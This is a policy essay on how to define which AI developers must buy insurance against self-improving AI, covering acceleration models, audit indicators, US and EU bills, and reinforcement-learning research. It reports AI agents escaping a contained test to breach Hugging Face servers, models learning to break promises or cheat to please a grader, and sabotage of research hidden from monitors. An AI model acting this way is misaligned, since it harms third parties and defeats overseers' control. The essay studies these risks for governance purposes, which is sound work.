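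Anthropic has drawn a line of roughly this kind for its customers. Willison (2026) quotes documentation in which the company says it limited Claude's usefulness for requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pre-training pipelines. This line depends on the subject of the work, regardless of how many people take part, so it would cover a coding agent that repairs training software. However, a customer wrongly affected by Anthropic's limit loses only some help with a request, while a mistake in an insurance rule could cost a developer millions of dollars.

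### How much of the work AI already does

The leading laboratories have already automated much of their work. Ginns et al. and Cunningham et al. have collected the companies' own figures.

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that its models write | Over 80%, up from low single figures in early 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that AI leads | 26% |
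| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per researcher | Up elevenfold in five months of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | Up a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 |

The first two rows show that the choice of measure can determine who must buy insurance. A law that required insurance once AI wrote half of a developer's code would easily cover Anthropic, while a law that required insurance once AI led half of the research would not. The code test would also cover companies that use AI to write ordinary websites. Even a hundredfold increase can leave a small share, since 0.1% of research compute would grow to only 10%.

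The quality of a model's research work is harder to measure than the amount of code it writes. Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. A model that chooses well can do more for progress than one that writes a lot of code, but neither figure shows whether progress will keep accelerating.

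### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a developer hired no more people and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, avoiding the disputed term. In their model, C is the AI's capability and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. But discoveries usually become harder as the easy ones run out, which works against this feedback.

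The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In its simplest form, progress in algorithms accelerates if

(elasticity of new improvements to A) + (elasticity of new improvements to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The first term shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and the product shows how strongly AI contributes to its own progress. To make the condition easier to measure, the economists combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. The condition then becomes

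r × s × m > 1.

Here r is the return to research, which compares the growth rate of A with that of research effort. The second factor, s, is the percentage rise in research effort when C rises by 1%, and m is the percentage rise in C when A rises by 1%.

Past estimates have both A and research effort growing about threefold a year, so r is about 1. For C, the economists use a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% rise in A adds about 0.065 points to the index, so m is about 6.5. On this scale, s is roughly the proportional rise in research effort per point. Progress therefore accelerates if s is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

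Recent experience suggests a smaller gain. After scores had risen by 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be growing.

To compare a case that fades with one that accelerates, suppose each unit of research effort adds the same absolute amount to A, which makes r equal to 1. Research effort then rises in proportion to A^(s × m). The second doubling of A requires twice as much improvement as the first, so it takes less time only if research effort has more than doubled in the meantime. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months.

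| | Fading case, s = 0.09 | Accelerating case, s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| r × s × m | 0.585 | 1.3 |
| Research effort after A doubles | 1.5 times as much | 2.46 times as much |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 2/1.5 = 1.33 | 2/2.46 = 0.81 |
| First five doublings, in months | 8, 10.7, 14.2, 19.0, 25.3 | 8, 6.5, 5.3, 4.3, 3.5 |
| Total time for a 32-fold gain | 77 months | 28 months |

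In the accelerating case, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 43 months if nothing else changed. Something would slow the doublings before then, perhaps a shortage of chips or data. The fading case isn't necessarily safe, because a 32-fold gain within six and a half years would still be large, and the developer could also add people and chips.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, including later stages of training, has been growing tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold a year, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold for s would fall to about 0.07. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold instead of below it. An insurer could use the formula to decide which facts to collect, but a legislature could not sensibly make it the legal test yet.

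### Spurts and other routes to acceleration

Acceleration can also be brief. Suppose that training requires two processes costing 50 units each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the first process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in the search for faster algorithms. An insurer that measured progress during a spurt might charge for an acceleration that was about to end.

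AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at messier work. The economists consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow acceleration might do little for the rest of the economy. But a system that finds faster algorithms might also be good at finding flaws in other people's software, so an insurer could not assume narrow progress was harmless.

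Money provides another feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. In principle, this loop could sustain acceleration even if AI did no research. A test based only on whether AI systems work on AI would miss a company growing this way, although a compute threshold would probably catch it.

### An industry can amplify progress when no company does

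Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the process much as an epidemiologist describes an infection. An infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person, and research feeds on itself if each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size. The corresponding number is

R_AI = (χ × a) / σ.

The letter a stands for how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity. χ is the fraction of that potential gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

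In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R_AI starts below 1, rises above it and then falls back, while a stays at 3. At the start, half of the potential gain survives (χ = 0.5) and σ is 2, so R_AI is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. A fifth of the way to the limit of current methods, χ has risen to 0.88 and σ to 2.5, so R_AI is 1.06. Halfway there, nearly all of the gain survives, but research has become so hard (σ = 4) that R_AI is back to about 0.75. An annual inspection could miss the whole rise and fall if it happened quickly enough. Burtsev also shows that fast progress does not prove self-amplification, since a developer with enough staff and chips can advance quickly when R_AI is below 1. Conversely, a system whose R_AI has only just passed 1 may look as if it is making ordinary progress.

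The model's most awkward result for insurance is that gains can grow across several connected laboratories even if they would shrink in each laboratory alone. Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement in one can lead to improvements in the others. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at one of three laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.2 in each of the others. A laboratory working alone would see its gains shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. But if all three start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other two in the next cycle, a total of 1.1. After ten cycles, the isolated laboratory's gain has shrunk to about 0.03, while each connected laboratory's gain has grown to about 2.6.

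These numbers form a matrix, and the test is whether its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. In Burtsev's comparison, an open industry in which every laboratory was below 1 went from human-level to superhuman AI in 2.8 years. A closed industry whose leading laboratory was exactly at 1 took 6.1 years, even though it put in more effort. Burtsev chose these parameters for illustration, so the years are not forecasts.

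A test applied one company at a time could therefore exempt all three laboratories in the example, even if every assessor measured correctly. Regulators could instead estimate the figure for the whole industry and require insurance from every laboratory that contributes substantially to it. They could also count the effect of each laboratory's work on its rivals. In the example, each laboratory's total would then be 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. But companies would then pay more for publishing useful research, including research on safety, unless the rule made an exception for it. Nobody has measured these effects between real companies.

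### What an auditor could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. The indicators include experiments, staff surveys and company records. The table shows seven that an insurer or regulator could try to audit.

| Indicator | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
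| Use of compute | Amounts that go to training, experiments and running AI for research | Someone must classify each computing job |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a share of all AI research spending | It also rises when a company buys chips for larger models |
| Permissions | Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Written permissions may differ from actual practice |
| Defects | Faults in a random sample of AI-written work, and when reviewers found them | Companies may define faults and reviews differently |
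| Subversion | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Systems may escape detection |
| Major decisions | Staff reports of AI's role in starting training runs or releasing models | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding compared with directing and reviewing AI | Tracking raises privacy concerns |

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They consider compute use, capital share, major decisions and subversion good candidates for it. Insurers would probably find compute use and capital share most useful, because an accountant can compare them with invoices and payroll. If a company raises its compute spending from $3 billion to $9 billion while spending $1 billion on staff, its capital share rises from 75% to 90%. The breakdown of compute would then show whether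 the money went to AI systems doing research or to a larger training run.

Reports of subversion need more care, because a company that pays a higher premium for each reported incident has a reason not to look for incidents. Another of the 14 indicators could help. It is an exercise in which testers instruct a model to sabotage research and count how often the company's monitors notice. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted attempts and nine real ones, there were probably about ten real attempts, provided that real attempts are no harder to spot than planted ones. The insurer could charge for weak monitoring without punishing the company for finding problems.

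A drop in the number of researchers is a poor trigger for requiring insurance because it could come very late. Researchers may become more valuable while AI can do most of a research project but still needs help with the rest, so a company might keep hiring until automation is nearly complete.

The share of the research budget spent on running AI for research, S, links this evidence to the acceleration formula. Under certain assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues show that s equals γ × S, where γ measures how much a more capable model adds compared with running more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest that γ lies between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, s reaches the threshold of about 0.15 when S is roughly 51%. If γ is 0.15, s could never reach the threshold this way, because S would have to exceed 100%. Outsiders have almost no data on S, which makes it one of the most useful figures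 an insurer could request.

### Bans, limits and monitoring in recent bills

Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement until a new federal agency approved it. According to Stan, who relies on CNBC's report of a summary, the ban would also cover models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. These changes are easier to identify than self-improvement in general, because a developer can record who altered a control and when. This part of the ban would not cover an engineer asking a model to tidy up the training software, but the part on self-improvement might.

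The bill separately requires insurance before any release, whether or not the model has improved itself. This avoids using the most disputed term to decide who must insure, but a laboratory that used a dangerous model only for its own research might never need a policy. The bill would also put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. They could collect much of the evidence in the table above, though the law would have to let them share it with insurers.

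The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November 2026 that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of progress and recursive self-improvement.

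The draft would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use. It could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

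A limit on capability growth needs a reliable way to measure it. METR could not tell for certain whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so a legal limit set at a doubling would have led to a dispute. A limit could also delay progress without preventing it, because a developer that reached its annual limit in August could keep finding better algorithms and apply them all in January. Limits on inputs such as chips are easier to enforce, but better algorithms would gradually make them less effective.

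California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, relies mainly on inputs and delays. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 2027, such a developer could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research. After last changing a model, it would also have to wait for a period before using that model to automate frontier research. During the wait it could still sell access to the model and use it for safety and security. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill sets minimum spending on safety and could lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance.

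SB 27 uses money and compute to determine which companies it covers, and mentions automated research only in its rules on what those companies may do. An insurance law could copy this structure. Companies might still relabel their work, since a tool that helps a model find faults in its own reasoning could count as safety research, capabilities research or both.

Burtsev's model suggests that the delay could slow self-amplifying gains but not stop them, because it does not change R_AI. When research is very fast, their doubling time approaches τ × ln 2 / ln R_AI, where τ is the time before an improvement begins to help later research. If R_AI is 1.5, raising τ from six months to twelve increases the doubling time from about 10 months to 21. A compute cap that only reduces the amount of research would not stop the gains from amplifying either, though a cap that changed how much AI contributed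 to the work could have a larger effect.

A fourth bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is mostly a means of collecting information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, CAISI would track the extent to which AI systems research and develop later models. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review. The bill would not limit research, but the resulting records could give insurers the history they need to set prices.

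### The argument over a speed limit

Supporters of a limit mainly want more time. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors, hope the bill would slow development and leave more time for safety research. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration poses dangers similar to those Ord describes.

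How soon this might matter is uncertain. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, while skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would begin at about that time.

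*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the risks of rapid improvement from those of handing AI development to agents. Even if progress were slow, an agent could sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised copy of a model on the developer's own servers. Limiting the speed of progress would do little to prevent this, but checks on what agents may do without approval could help whether progress is fast or slow.

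In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) doubts the standard argument that an AI system able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib warns that rules aimed at an unlikely danger could obstruct useful work, including safety breakthroughs, and distract people from more serious risks. Salib's argument is a good reason to avoid a definition broad enough to cover ordinary programming. It is a weaker objection to insuring laboratories, because their owners can order a system to improve AI whatever the system wants.

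Automation may also make supervision easier. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unpopular with human staff. But agents can produce work faster than people can check it, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes. A blanket ban would prevent the benefits as well as the dangers, so the SAFE AI Act's power to set levels of oversight seems better suited.

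Companies also have conflicting incentives. The programmer Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should prevent its own staff from using that model. No leading laboratory would want to do this while its rivals carried on, so a voluntary limit is unlikely to last. A legal limit would bind competitors in the same country but could give those elsewhere an advantage. Scientific American suggests that the huge infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor. Inspectors could easily find large data centres but would still have to learn what the computers inside were doing.

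The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends giving the government more capacity to understand automated research. It wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines on managing rapid improvement. It also wants to speed up defensive and commercial uses of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to make CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. CAISI would first have to decide which of the competing definitions to use.

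## Drawing the line by training method, autonomy and stage of work

A coverage test based on self-improvement depends on facts that laboratories mostly keep private. Lawmakers could instead base the test on how much autonomy a system has, which method its developer used to train it, or whether the developer has released it. These sound easier to observe than the pace of a company's research.

### From model to agent in an afternoon

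A model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, memory, permissions and time to run. Suppose that at noon a model can only answer questions in a chat window. By five o'clock, an engineer has written a short loop that feeds each answer back in as the next input, connected the model to a command line, and given it a file for notes, the password to a cloud account and permission to work through the night. The model's parameters have not changed. If the law required insurance for agents, the company would have crossed the line that afternoon, and it could cross back in a minute by deleting the password. Hobbyists can make the same changes to a published model.

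Running time alone can greatly increase the risk. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, or about 10% after 100 steps. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds for eight hours takes 2,880 steps, which raises the chance to about 94%.

Tools and permissions determine how much damage a harmful step can do. Pistillo (2025) observes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a system for automating AI research may need access to computing power and to the developer's code and security details. Someone at the company has to grant this access, so an insurer could at least ask who granted it and when.

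### Scales of autonomy

A law that required insurance above a certain level of autonomy would need a way to measure autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard method. The table compares their scale with those in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026).

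| Scale | What determines the level | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mirsky, L0 to L5 | How much the agent does alone, and whether it knows when to hand over to a person | Handovers, but only by testing the agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.1 to A.5 | The range of tasks, up to all tasks without oversight | The list of permitted tasks and the approval steps |
| Feng and colleagues, five levels | The role left to the user | Approval steps in the software and its logs |
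| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Five levels of ability, with a separate level for the freedom the agent is allowed | Permissions from the settings, ability from tests |

A higher autonomy level does not always mean a more dangerous system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but places them at Mirsky's L2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. An L3 agent would notice this and hand control to a person. A law that required insurance from L3 upwards would therefore exempt agents that continue with tasks they can't handle, while covering agents that hand those tasks over.

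Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has a different problem. Its lowest level is for systems that can do a single automated task, so a program that only designed better training algorithms, all year and without supervision, might rank there.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can separate from ability. They show how one example agent could handle the same request, for help in understanding the economic effects of generative AI, at each of the five levels. This separation fits the way agents work in practice, and it suits insurers because software can record each request for approval. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares criteria for classifying agents, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An insurer that used one of these evaluations would be measuring ability rather than autonomy.

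Features that leave records with someone other than the developer are the easiest to verify. A cloud company knows how long a job ran and on how many chips, and a bank knows which programs can make payments. Memory files and approval logs stay with the developer, who could alter them. Even accurate logs would not show whether the person who approved an action had reviewed it first.

Autonomy alone would also be a very broad test, since an AI office assistant that files expense claims has tools, memory and permissions too. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) describes autonomy as a sliding scale on which people give up more control at each level. Autonomy therefore works better for setting premiums, which can rise gradually along that scale, than for deciding which research must be insured, which requires a cutoff.

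The European Union has no autonomy threshold. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued in June 2026 that the AI Act already covers agents and needs no update for them, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The European Commission's help desk for the Act has called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another model. Some researchers fear that a model trained this way will learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Observers can't detect this from the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

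Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then followed three steps:

1. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
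2. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A model that sided with the grader would break it more often after reading that the grader wanted the task finished.

The researchers used training because a model that read the same claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

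| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 programming evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks, though the trend varied in strength. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 percentage points to 86.

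Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on the grader's preferences as developers expand this kind of training, because following those preferences scores well across many kinds of task. Varied training could favour this general strategy because each specialised trick applies to fewer problems. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 problems of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind can help on all 1,000. If the problems are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specialised trick can help on at most 10, but guessing what the grader wants can still help on all 1,000.

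The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a risk insurers should care about, but much weaker evidence for a law that covers every use of it. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late stages of the same run, so such a law would cover both versions in the table, even though their gaps were 16 and 78 points. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings but not others. An insurer would learn more from repeating their test on a particular model than from knowing which training method its developer used.

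### Why naming a method works badly

Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, control robots and make chatbots more polite. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so a rule that made the method expensive could discourage safety training. Small technical choices within the method can also greatly change its effect on a model. In one experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding up the reward over a whole answer moved a model more than six times as far from its original behaviour, on a standard statistical measure, as averaging the reward over its tokens.

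Developers could also get much the same result under another name. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and the grader gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Write g(y) for the change to the parameters that would make answer y more likely. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction of

average of reward(y) × g(y) = (200/1,000) × average of g(y) over the correct answers,

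because the wrong answers contribute nothing. A second laboratory could throw away the 800 wrong answers and fine-tune its model on the other 200. Its first update would point in exactly the same direction and differ only in size. More elaborate methods also make wrong answers less likely, so the two approaches are not always equivalent. But a law that named only reinforcement learning would cover the first laboratory and exempt the second.

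Lawmakers could respond by naming training on a model's own outputs as well. This would cover the second laboratory, along with any company that fine-tunes a customer-service model on its own best replies. It would still miss cases where one model influences another without supplying any text to copy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge model to the model it scores through the scores alone.

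Records of the training data would not settle the question either, because a student model can develop traits that differ from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes experiments with teachers that favoured different shades of red. Some students came to prefer a related shade to their own teacher's.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts the tactics companies might use against the AI Act by whether they concern the Act's scope, its exemptions or its categories. A rule based on training methods would invite all three kinds, since developers usually choose what to call their own techniques.

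Some treaty proposals define forbidden research by what it would achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published one such draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban on research that hinders verification could presumably apply to a method for training large models on scattered chips that inspectors would not find.

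Renaming a project would not exempt it under this wording. However, someone would have to judge what a piece of research might lead to, and biologists have had the same difficulty with gain-of-function rules. A better way to compress models could help a hospital run one on its own computers and also help a developer hide a large project. In its draft, the institute accepts that the rule will cover a lot of research it doesn't need to, which makes sense if the alternative is extinction. A legislature that wanted developers to insure themselves and carry on working would find such a broad rule harder to justify.

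### Training, internal use and release

The duty to insure could begin when a developer starts training a model, when its staff first use the model, or when it releases the model to customers. Existing laws and bills use different starting points. Huxiu compares the European and state rules, and *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a forum post, describes a federal bill.

| Law or bill | When duties begin | Unreleased models |
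|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When a developer places a model on the EU market | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Main disclosures at deployment | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Development counts as a trigger, but the main disclosures come at deployment | Internal risk assessments and an annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | When training passes 10^26 operations | Covered above that line |

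Khanna's bill would require insurance before release, which is too late for the danger Hanson had in mind. Suppose a laboratory finishes model A in January, uses A to build B by May, uses B to build C by September, and then sells only C. It buys its first policy in September, after A and B have spent months doing uninsured research with access to the company's code and chips. If C is too dangerous to sell, the laboratory never needs a policy. It could also sell and insure a weaker model while keeping C for its own research.

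These delays can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every three and a half months, then after a six-month delay a laboratory's newest internal model could handle tasks more than three times as long as the model it was releasing.

An internal-use trigger would cover A and B once staff start using them. Lawmakers would have to say whether testing counts as use, because a developer tests a model before relying on it. Requiring insurance from training onward avoids this question but makes developers insure runs that fail or produce nothing dangerous. Charging a small premium during training and raising it when the model first gets tools or network access would reduce that cost.

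### The July 2026 escape

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The unreleased model did most of the damage, and OpenAI described it as "not intended for public release".

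OpenAI later reported that there had been warnings before the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). In late May, a team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the research on reinforcement learning has some practical relevance.

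The three possible starting points for insurance would have had very different results.

| Insurance required from | The unreleased model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Insured | Insured |
| First internal use | Insured only if testing counts as use | Insured only if testing counts as use |
| Release | Not insured | Insured from 9 July, after the incident had begun |

Even Sol's policy would have led to a dispute in the last case. OpenAI released Sol while the incident was under way, though the agents did not compromise Hugging Face's systems until later. The insurer could have claimed that the loss began before the policy did, or refused to pay for the part of the damage caused by the unreleased model. If a policy had been in force from the start of training, the insurer could have required OpenAI to report the May and June alerts while there was still time to stop the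 test.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But insurers may have trouble building a record of losses from such cases. Hugging Face has not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable and has worked with it on repairs, Huxiu reports.

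### The European research exemption

European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. The dispute turns on three provisions:

- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of its definition of a general-purpose model until they reach the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.
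- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world.

On the simplest reading, the exemption applied because OpenAI was testing a model it had not put on sale. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. The weakness in this reading, according to MLex (2026), is that the Act does not explain what happens to the exemption when containment fails. OpenAI meant to run a contained test, but the agents affected real systems.

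Writing before the incident, Pistillo argues that the Act covers much more internal work than it first appears to. Its preamble treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Another provision says that putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. A research model needs tools and permissions to be useful, so a laboratory nearly always builds it into a system. On the opposite reading, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt its most capable general-purpose models, which would be odd.

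The same passage also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A company would have difficulty claiming this exclusion for a model that designs its next product. But if it used the model only in California, it could argue that the model was not used in the EU.

Pistillo reads the Act's exemption for scientific research as narrow because the Act distinguishes it from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a small contained experiment on how models learn would be exempt, but using thousands of agents to improve a commercial model would not. The analogy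 is persuasive as policy, though a court might hesitate to borrow limits from a law about chemicals.

LawAI's article argues more directly that the incident probably fell within the Act because Sol, which was headed to market, took part in the attack. A useful report on the incident would also have to describe the unreleased model. This argument would not cover an accident that involved only internal models. Another obstacle, according to the article, is the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property but was apparently written with physical objects in mind. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages.

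The exemption can also cover too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may apply to ordinary academic work despite its exceptions for science and open-source software. An insurance law that copied the exemption could therefore leave an escape from a leading laboratory uninsured while requiring a university to pay for insurance.

### The Commission's inquiries

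The Commission has begun to test how far its powers reach. In late August, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Among other things, officials asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

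As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales. A regulation in force since August sets out how the Commission can obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts (published by the Future of Life Institute as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

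California may settle the question by changing its law. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. The Institute for Law & AI wants the reporting duty to apply to the developer instead of each model, so that it covers every foundation model the company has released, uses internally or is still training. This is partly because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the unreleased model in the July breach passed 10^26 operations. An insurance requirement written the same way would have covered the whole incident, whichever model was responsible and whatever OpenAI planned to do with it.

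## Open-weight copies, distilled models and fine-tuned versions

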